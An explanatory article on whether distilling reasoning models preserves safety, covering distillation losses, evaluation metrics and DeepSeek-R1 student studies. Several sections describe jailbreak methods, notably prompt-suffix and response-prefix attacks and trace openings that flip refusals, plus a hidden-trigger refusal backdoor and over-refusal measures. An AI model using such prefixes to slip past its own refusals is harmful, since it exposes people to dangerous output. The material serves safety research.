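# Whether distillation preserves the safety properties of teacher models

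## What is distillation, and which safety properties could it carry over?

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to move the abilities of a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, and sometimes to combine several specialist models in one. They have made many small open models this way, including those that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

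Developers usually judge a distilled student by its capabilities, such as how many mathematics problems it can now solve. But after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, the teacher has normally also been trained to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation check whether the teacher's task abilities carry over, but not whether its safety behavior does. The student may also have had its own safety training, which distillation can damage.

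### One prompt, three ways to learn from it

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

Suppose a developer sends the teacher the prompt "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?" and the teacher answers: "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three first tokens are possible, with these invented probabilities:

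| First token | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| It | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Yes | 0.02 | 0.50 |

**Response distillation** trains the student on the teacher's text. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example answers, with a model as the author of the examples. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy on each token the teacher wrote:

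$$L_{\text{response}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the student's probability. The student gave the first token, "No", a probability of 0.20, so that token contributes −ln 0.20 = 1.61. An update shifts the weights to make "No" more likely, and if its probability rises to 0.40, the contribution falls to 0.92. The same happens at later tokens, such as "The" and "mixture", across thousands of prompts.

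This method uses only the teacher's text, which doesn't show that the teacher assigned "It" four times the probability of "Yes". But anyone who can collect the teacher's answers can use the method.

**Logit distillation** trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, written $q$ below, for every possible next token $a$:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t \sum_a q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

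The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two distributions agree. For the first token, it is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.30) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.50), or about 1.18. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that minimizing the KL divergence is the same as minimizing cross-entropy against the teacher's full set of probabilities, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the student.

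In principle, training a student on the teacher's probabilities and training it on the teacher's sampled answers have the same target. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanatory post by an AI company, notes that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. In practice, a dataset holds only one or a few answers per prompt, so a student trained on them receives less information about that distribution, which can matter a great deal. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students picked up much of this behavior when trained on the teachers' probabilities but almost none when trained on their text.

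**On-policy distillation** reverses the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher scores it token by token:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t \left[ \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means an average over answers that the student itself produces. If the student opens with "Yes", the bracket equals ln 0.50 − ln 0.02 = 3.22, a penalty, and training makes "Yes" less likely. If it opens with "No", the bracket equals −1.50, and training makes "No" more likely. The average, weighted by how often the student picks each token, is about 1.71. This is the reverse KL divergence, called "reverse" because the weights are the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Thinking Machines compares training on teacher text to watching a chess grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having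 a teacher grade each of your own moves.

How much this reveals about the teacher depends on the implementation. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) distinguishes versions that compare the whole vocabulary, versions that compare a few top-ranked tokens, and versions that use only the token the student wrote. The last version takes little compute, but Song and Zheng explain that lowering the probability of a token the teacher rates as unlikely does not identify a good replacement, and that a token the student almost never writes gets little direct correction. A student that almost never opens with a refusal may therefore be slow to learn to do so with this method.

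The teacher's scores also depend on what the student has already written. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from that reasoning. Similarly, a teacher that would have refused a harmful request might not penalize the student's later tokens once the student is halfway through complying.

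### The properties at stake

"Safety" covers several behaviors, and a single score would hide cases where a model improves on one and gets worse on another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models produced stereotypes on harmless prompts more often (10.50% vs. 4.91%), but they leaked private data far less in one attack setting (49.70% vs. 96.53%).

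*Refusal* means declining a harmful request. Researchers test it with fixed lists of harmful prompts, such as HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each response. A model can also respond safely without refusing. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, *DeepSeek-R1* counts a response as safe if it engages with the question and warns about the risks, and puts flat rejections in a separate class. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar unsafe rates on this test, 9.0% and 10.7%, but o1 rejected 50.4% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3.6%.

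*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. It needs a separate test because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. XSTest, for example, uses legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones. *SafeSteer* (2026) used 805 harmless instructions and searched the responses for stock refusal phrases. For the teacher, it added a model judge to catch errors in the phrase matching. The teacher, which the researchers had deliberately steered toward refusal, declined nearly all 805 instructions. Its student did not over-refuse, so not all of the teacher's behavior carried over.

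*Honesty* here means that a model asserts only what it has grounds to assert and admits when it does not know. One measure is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* tested this with questions about events after the models' training data ended, and the distilled models declined only 8.15% of them.

*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap is 30 points. Averaging these gaps over all groups, weighted by size, gives the expected calibration error. Thinking Machines, drawing on earlier research, warns that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual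 accuracy, which would make the student poorly calibrated.

*Harm avoidance* concerns the decisions a model makes rather than how it responds to harmful requests. ManagerBench tests it with workplace scenarios in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model gives up the operational gain. Control scenarios, where only property is at risk, detect models that are simply overcautious. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) shows that harm avoidance can change without a refusal test detecting it. Training Qwen3-32B to accept harm in such dilemmas lowered its harm avoidance from 50.6% to 24.9%, but its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench showed no statistically significant change, going from 4.5% to 5.5%.

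*Self-identification* is the name and developer that a model gives when a user asks what it is. Testers ask the question in various wordings and count the false answers.

### Attack success rate, with and without the reasoning

Studies most often measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response. If a model gives unsafe responses to 12 of 50 harmful prompts, its rate is 24%, and a lower rate is safer. Many studies use the term for plain harmful requests as well as for prompts designed to trick the model.

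Counting safe responses is more complicated for reasoning models because harmful content can appear in either the final answer or the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text the model writes first. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) count a response as safe only if both parts are safe, while other studies judge only the answer.

Judging the reasoning trace as well as the answer can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) judged the two separately for a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 on StrongREJECT. Out of every 1,000 responses, 521 were unsafe in both the answer and the trace, 13 only in the answer and 252 only in the trace. The attack success rate is 53.4% if only answers are judged and 78.6% if unsafe traces count too.

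The higher figure is the right one to use if users or other software can see the trace, because unsafe content in it can reach them. If the product hides the trace, the lower figure is closer to what reaches people. The higher figure is also less certain. When Yun and colleagues checked automatic judges against human labels, every judge was less accurate on traces than on answers. GPT-4o, the best of them, was 90% accurate on answers and 85% on traces, while HarmBench's own judge fell from 87% to 63%.

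### Two comparisons

A student's attack success rate means little without something to set it against, and there are two candidates. Comparing the student with its teacher tests whether safety was transferred. Comparing it with its starting model, the same model before distillation, tests whether safety was lost. The answers can point in opposite directions, as these invented attack success rates show:

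| Starting model | Before distillation | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pretrained | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10% | 33% | 35% |

The student that began as a pretrained model became much safer through distillation, but it still gives unsafe responses four times as often as its teacher. It gained part of the teacher's safety and lost none of its own, since it had little to lose. The student that began as an instruction-tuned model gives more than three times as many unsafe responses as it did before distillation. A developer who compared it only with its teacher would miss this decline and report a success, because the student is still slightly safer than the teacher.

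*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this second kind of loss: distillation on harmless tasks made instruction-tuned students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Both comparisons must apply the same counting rule to the two models. An instruction-tuned starting model often writes no reasoning trace, while the student trained from it does. If the judge counts traces as well as answers, the student has an extra place to fail, which may explain part of the measured loss in safety.

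### Safeguards outside the weights

The behavior discussed so far is stored in a model's weights, but a commercial product usually has a second layer of protection around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply through verification programs to use Mythos. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic described the safeguards as classifiers, "separate AI systems" that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding.

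Training on a model's outputs cannot copy this layer. If the training data include a filter's refusal messages, a student may learn to imitate them, but the filter and the account checks stay with the original developer.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports safety results for the model with and without an external risk control system. The system matches each user query against a list of keywords and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which decides whether to retract the response. On DeepSeek's 1,120 test questions, it cut unsafe responses from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. A student should therefore be compared with R1 without the filter. A student that reproduced R1's own behavior exactly would give unsafe responses to 25.2% of these questions, and comparing it with the filtered product would make it look as though distillation had tripled the rate.

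## How much safety do models lose when they are distilled for reasoning?

The best-documented cases are the six reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released alongside it in January 2025. They have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made them, and the supplement to the paper's Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives more detail. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety in response to the journal's reviewers.

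### What DeepSeek trained the students on

The training set holds 804,745 examples. Mathematics makes up 49%, code 26%, and science and logic problems 2.5%. The remaining 22% is a "general" category that includes creative writing, question answering and role-play. DeepSeek lists no safety category. It took part of the general data from the fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model. That set may have contained some refusals, but DeepSeek does not mention any in the supplement.

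DeepSeek trained each student on this data for two or three passes, using SFT only. R1 itself went through four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs, mostly on problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on the same 800,000 or so examples that the students received.
4. A second round of RL, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

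The documented safety training came in stage 4. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, trained a reward model to tell the two apart, and used its scores to reward R1. The reward model scored the reasoning trace as well as the answer. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

The students had no safety training stage. They also learned to reason from a version of R1 that had not yet had its own safety training. DeepSeek describes the data as R1's output, but it sampled the reasoning traces from the model after stage 2.

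DeepSeek warns in its ethics statement that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections. The warning is about R1, but it applies equally to the public models that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make the students. DeepSeek's safety report covers R1 and V3 but not the students, so the measurements below come from outside researchers.

How much safety each student could lose depended on its starting model, which the supplement lists:

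| Student | Starting model | Training before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Only pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Only pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Only pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Only pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Only pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned |

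Of the students in the table, only the 70B model, developed by Meta, had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones before distillation, so only its results can show how distillation affects existing safety training.

### A sevenfold rise in attack success

Li and colleagues at Huawei reported the largest loss of safety, after testing 32 open models from 13 families in January 2026. They used about 22,000 prompts from five datasets (AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT). A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged each response nine times, and they used the majority verdict. A response counted as safe only if both its reasoning trace and its answer were safe.

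They ran the prompts unchanged and also under two kinds of attack. A prompt-suffix attack adds text to the end of the user's request, and a response-prefix attack puts words at the start of the model's reply. Each attack had a milder and a stronger version.

Five of the 32 models were distilled from R1, and Li and colleagues compared each with the model they took to be its starting point. A prompt-suffix attack succeeded on 58.6% of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions (about 305) with the distilled 70B Llama model, compared with 7.9% (about 41) with the Llama model without distillation.

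The other four students did not follow this pattern. Two, made from Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, resisted suffix attacks better than their starting models did. On SORRY-Bench, under the stronger suffix attack, the rate fell from 16.07% for Qwen3-8B to 9.04% for its student. Li and colleagues report negligible improvement for the students made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

They nevertheless conclude that distillation for reasoning generally brings "a systematic degradation of safety alignment." Their ranking method helps explain why. For each dataset, they rank a model by the attack that worked best against it, which was usually a response-prefix attack. The Qwen3-8B student resisted that attack no better than Qwen3-8B did, with a rate of 37.25% on SORRY-Bench compared with 36.49%. A worst-case ranking gives almost no weight to better resistance to the weaker attack, and the R1 students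 ranked as one of the three most vulnerable families.

### Is the Llama comparison a fair one?

Li and colleagues report the 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the student's starting model. Meta built both on the same pretrained model but released them as separate instruction-tuned versions, so some of the 50.7-point gap may be a difference between the two releases.

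Counting unsafe traces also works against the student, since Llama writes no traces. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can matter by judging traces and answers separately for R1 and its six original students, then pooling the results. On StrongREJECT, 36.5% of answers were unsafe, and another 22.4% of responses had a safe answer but an unsafe trace. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts disguised to get past refusals, the figures were 43.0% and 8.1%.

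As a rough check, if unsafe traces with safe answers added the full 22.4 points to the 70B student's AdvBench score, its rate of unsafe answers would still be about 36%, more than four times the 7.9% for Llama 3.1. The counting rule could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Classifier errors are a smaller worry. Li and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes flags a trace just for discussing a harmful request that the model goes on to refuse. In their example, it labeled such a trace "unsafe" about 10% of the time. A majority of nine votes would almost always correct an error that rare, but voting would not help with traces that the classifier mislabels most of the time.

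The Qwen3-8B pair avoids the problem of unequal traces, because Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode and both models wrote traces in this test. The pair's weakness is that DeepSeek's paper can't confirm which model the student started from. Li and colleagues state that it was the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, but the student dates from May 2025 and is not among the six in the paper.

The three remaining students began as pretrained models, which had little refusal training to lose. When the student of Qwen2.5-32B resists an attack better than Qwen2.5-32B does, it has gained some safety from a low starting point. Only two pairs in the study could therefore show a loss of safety training. Under suffix attacks, one model became much less safe and the other became safer, so showing a systematic loss would require evidence from other studies.

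### The 70B student and its actual starting model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70B student with the correct starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used four sets of harmful tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. They scored the final responses here and analyzed the reasoning traces separately, so the student had no extra place to fail. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, converted from the safety rates that they report:

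| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench: 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| MITRE: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Code interpreter: 500 requests to misuse a code-running tool | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Spear phishing: 200 conversations with a simulated victim | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

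The student did worse than its starting model on all four tests, but by very different amounts. Its unsafe rate almost doubled on the code interpreter test and rose by about 7 points on AirBench. The difference on MITRE was only 18 requests, which could be chance. On spear phishing, the starting model already attacked the victim in 96% of conversations, so its score could hardly get worse.

These losses are much smaller than the 50.7 points that Li and colleagues found. Their test differed in that it used an attack, counted reasoning traces, and took its baseline from the wrong Llama model. It also used different tasks. Even under attack, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses to only 7.9% of AdvBench's direct harmful instructions, so the rate had far more room to rise.

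The averages also hide differences between topics. On AirBench, Llama 3.3 was more than 20 points safer than the student in categories such as security risks and operational misuse, but the student was 11 points safer on hateful and toxic content.

The student refused fewer harmful requests than Llama 3.3 but not fewer harmless ones, so distillation had not simply made it more willing to answer everything. Zhou and colleagues gave both models 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. Llama 3.3 fully refused 2.4% and the student 4.4%, a difference of five prompts.

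Zhou and colleagues also measured how useful the unsafe responses would be to someone with harmful aims. They took AirBench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models trained to rate qualities such as helpfulness. The student's answers scored higher. In the phishing test, a grader rated the student's persuasion, rapport and argumentation at 1.96 out of 5 on average, against 1.61 for Llama 3.3. The attack success rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts vague and detailed unsafe answers equally.

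Jiang and colleagues also found the 70B student less safe than Llama 3.3, using a different method. They collected responses to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak prompts, used a safety classifier to filter them down to 350 pairs, and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was safer. GPT-4o chose Llama 3.3 in 45.7% of the comparisons and the student in 32.3%. Because of the filtering, these percentages indicate which model is safer but not how often either gives an unsafe response.

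Jiang and colleagues also compared the same student with Llama-3.1-70B, the pretrained model on which Llama 3.3 is based, and the student was safer on 76.6% of the prompts. They suggest that this is because the student started from a model with thorough safety training. If so, distillation removed only part of what Meta had taught the model.

### The students and their teacher

Jiang and colleagues also tested all six original students and R1 on the same prompts, 310 from StrongREJECT and 250 from WildJailbreak. They chose Llama-Guard as the judge after comparing four automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses, where it was right 88.2% of the time. These are the shares of unsafe responses, again converted from safe ones:

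| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 80.8% | 51.2% |
| 7B student | 63.6% | 50.4% |
| 8B student | 53.4% | 51.2% |
| 14B student | 57.2% | 45.2% |
| 32B student | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| 70B student | 44.7% | 32.8% |
| R1 (teacher) | 15.3% | 37.2% |

On StrongREJECT, even the safest student gave unsafe responses almost three times as often as R1. On WildJailbreak the gap was much narrower, and the 70B student did slightly better than R1. But when the models sampled their words with some randomness, on a smaller set of 50 prompts, R1 was ahead by less than one point.

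R1's own weakness against jailbreaks, which are instructions that try to talk a model out of refusing, helps explain why the gap nearly closes. In DeepSeek's tests, described in the Nature supplement, adding jailbreaks raised the unfiltered R1's rate of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 85.9%. R1 handles plain harmful requests fairly well but resists jailbreaks much less, so it has less of that resistance to pass on to its distilled models.

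Part of R1's weakness may come from its reasoning training. R1 and V3 were trained from the same pretrained model, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. Zhou and colleagues got more mixed results, with R1 less safe than V3 on two of their cybersecurity tests but safer on AirBench. So a model can lose safety while learning to reason even without a teacher, and distillation may not be the only cause of the students' losses.

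The table also suggests that larger students are safer, which Jiang and colleagues list among their findings. Li and colleagues found the opposite for the R1 students, with larger models more vulnerable. The tests measure different things, since Li and colleagues ranked models by the most effective attack and Jiang and colleagues used fixed prompts. Size is also confounded with training, because the largest student is the only one of the original six that started from an instruction-tuned model. Its lead may owe as much to Meta's training as to its size.

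### Tests in Chinese

The studies above mostly used English prompts. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the six students in Chinese. On one of its two tasks, identifying risky content, average accuracy fell about two points, from 76.17% for the starting models to 74.00% for the students.

The same study reports an average of 73.63% across R1 and the six students. If these are simple averages, R1 scored about 71.4%, so the students were slightly worse than their starting models and slightly better than their teacher.

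This small loss is consistent with the large ones elsewhere, because recognizing risky content is a different skill from refusing to produce it. A pretrained model can recognize that a text describes a crime and still continue it. The average also covers six students, so it could hide a large drop in one of them.

### More recent students

All the students discussed so far date from 2025, and they share one teacher family and much the same approach to distillation. The loss figures are therefore best read as results for DeepSeek's 2025 distillation method, and a developer who adds a safety stage after distillation could get very different ones. Researchers still use these students as test cases. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (August 2026) tests its safety training on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was released 19 months earlier.

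Models can lose safety in distillation even when the teacher is safe and the goal is to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026) used responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to try to make instruction-tuned students more resistant to jailbreaks in several languages. The teacher's attack success rate was only 3.1%, but the rate for one student, Gemma-2-2B-IT, rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after distillation.

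Another student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change well within chance. It gave significantly fewer safe responses, but the difference was mostly invalid output rather than harmful content. These students were trained to resist jailbreaks rather than to reason, so the experiment is not a reason to revise the R1 figures. It does show that the loss also occurs with data other than DeepSeek's and teachers other than R1.

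Newer reasoning models may also have more safety to lose. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, released in July 2025, had an attack success rate of 1.97% on SORRY-Bench under the stronger suffix attack, compared with 16.07% for the earlier Qwen3-8B. If distilling new skills into a model this safe raised the rate to 10%, unsafe responses would increase fivefold, but the student would still look safer than Qwen3-8B.

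## Why does training on harmless reasoning weaken refusal?

Most of DeepSeek's training data was mathematics, code and science, so it isn't obvious why learning from it made the 70B student refuse fewer harmful requests. Researchers have proposed five causes:

- The student forgets its safety training.
- Its refusals depended on the first few words of a reply, which reasoning training changes.
- An internal signal for refusal shifts.
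- The student's reasoning produces excuses for complying.
- Training strengthens a general habit of following instructions.

All five explanations assume that the student could refuse before distillation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from pretrained models, so experiments on them can show how refusal fails but not what refusal ability was lost in distillation.

### Forgetting

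Training a model on a new task changes weights that its older abilities depend on, which can make those abilities worse. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their refusals. They suggested this kind of forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, it gave an explanation that began with "Plan the heist."

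Models fine-tuned on harmless reasoning still seem to recognize that robbing a bank is harmful. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

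A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the 84 models whose refusals had clearly weakened, compared with 87% in the rest. The weakened models still represented the harm in a request, but less of that signal remained where the answer starts. Cao and colleagues report that this change and the weaker refusals went together, but don't claim that one caused the other. The probe was also less reliable on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the separation at the request itself fell to 84% in the weakened models.

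A small amount of harmless training can weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples that conflicted strongly with the earlier safety training, examples that conflicted weakly and a random selection all damaged refusal to a similar degree. This counts against one version of the forgetting theory, in which a few unusual examples cause the damage by pushing the weights against the safety training.

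They also examined which words the fine-tuned model favored at each layer. The signal for refusal words still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the model kept the information it needed to refuse, but that information no longer determined its answer.

Training on mathematics seems to weaken refusal less than training on everyday instructions. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, clearly weakened refusal in only one of the eight models, OLMo-2-13B. Its compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. But these models answered without a reasoning trace, so the result may not apply to students that learn to write long traces.

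Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight other models on GSM8K. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose by about 5 percentage points on average, with almost no change in some models and a 14-point rise in Mixtral-8x7B. As a control, they trained the models only to copy text from the same problems, and the share barely changed. Seeing mathematical text was therefore not enough to weaken refusal, but copying is an easier task and may have changed the weights less.

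Yan and colleagues argue that reasoning and refusal compete for the same neurons. When they switched off neurons linked to refusal, harmful responses rose by 13 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with a 7-point fall in accuracy when they switched off randomly chosen neurons. They also built a score that is high only when training both lowers neuron activity on safety prompts and raises it on mathematics prompts. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful responses. For Phi-3.5-Mini the correlation was only 0.30, so the overlap may matter much more in some models than in others.

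### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A chat model that writes no reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern researchers call shallow safety. A reply that opens with "Sorry, I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, but after "Sure, I can", little stops the model from complying.

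A student trained on reasoning traces opens with something like "Okay, so I need to figure out" instead of either phrase. Its original safety training contained few if any refusals that begin this way.

In attacks tested by Li and colleagues, the effect of text resembling the start of a reasoning trace depended heavily on its position. The text was a phrase such as "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to" followed by the harmful task. Adding it as a suffix to the request raised attack success rates by 3 to 5 points, while adding it as a prefix to the reply raised them by 35 to 41. However, the text also included a promise to help, so a neutral opening might weaken refusal less.

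Guo and colleagues gave models that had lost their refusals a fixed refusal-style prefix, which cut the attack success rate by 50% without retraining. The opening words therefore matter a lot, but they don't account for all the lost safety. A more direct test would be to train a chat model on neutral traces and measure which of its old refusals survive.

### Where in the trace is the decision?

Reasoning models could decide to refuse before, during or after the reasoning trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues investigated when this happens in four open models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The first three learned to reason through distillation, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning.

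The researchers generated five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, detailed compliance. If whether the model complies were already determined before the trace, scores for one prompt should vary as much among answers from a single trace as among answers from all five.

The scores varied much less when the trace was held fixed, which shows that the trace influences whether these models refuse. For the two R1 students, fixing the trace roughly halved the standard deviation, from 0.21 to 0.11 for the Llama model and from 0.23 to 0.12 for the Qwen model. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the trace was complete.

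Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how early in a reasoning trace the outcome is settled. For each model, they picked 32 prompts for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. The outcome became clear gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but in R1-Distill-Llama-8B the first few sentences usually settled it, and often the first one was enough.

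Small differences in how a trace began could determine whether the model refused. For a request about identity theft, traces that began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" always led R1-Distill-Llama-8B to refuse. Traces that began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to almost full compliance, with an average score of 0.98. The same openings had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both students learned from R1. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' other examples, traces that begin with a statement that someone "is asking" for something also nearly always end in refusal.

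Refusal in these students looks about as shallow as in an ordinary chat model, but it depends on the first sentence of the trace instead of the first words of the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a student the form of deliberation without its full function. They can't confirm this, because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training. The researchers also chose the 32 prompts selectively, leaving out requests that a model refuses or answers regardless of its trace.

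### The refusal direction

The activations at any point in a model form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction among these vectors largely controls refusal in chat models. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

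Adding the direction $r$ to the activations makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. If fine-tuning moves this direction, later layers that depend on the old one may no longer produce a refusal.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on a mixture of logical reasoning and general dialogue. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely it stayed aligned with the original direction. It drifted in all three models, fastest during the first of ten passes through the data. The drift was strong in the deeper layers, near the output.

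They then tested whether the drift matters by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{drift}}$$

The penalty grows when training changes how far the activations extend along the original refusal direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction drifted less and the models lost less safety, without losing any of their new skills. Values of 1 or 2 protected safety better but made the models worse at the task.

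This is good evidence that drift contributes to the loss of refusal, though the penalty may also protect refusal in other ways, because it limits how much the activations can change overall. The training data mixed reasoning with dialogue, so it is unclear how much of the drift came from each. Du and colleagues' improved method also adds about 1,000 safety examples, so its better results can't be attributed to the direction alone.

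A single direction seems to explain less of the refusal behavior in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed that direction from their four models, compliance with harmful requests rose, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tests. Refusal in these models is apparently harder to separate from other abilities, so protecting one direction during distillation may not be enough to preserve refusal.

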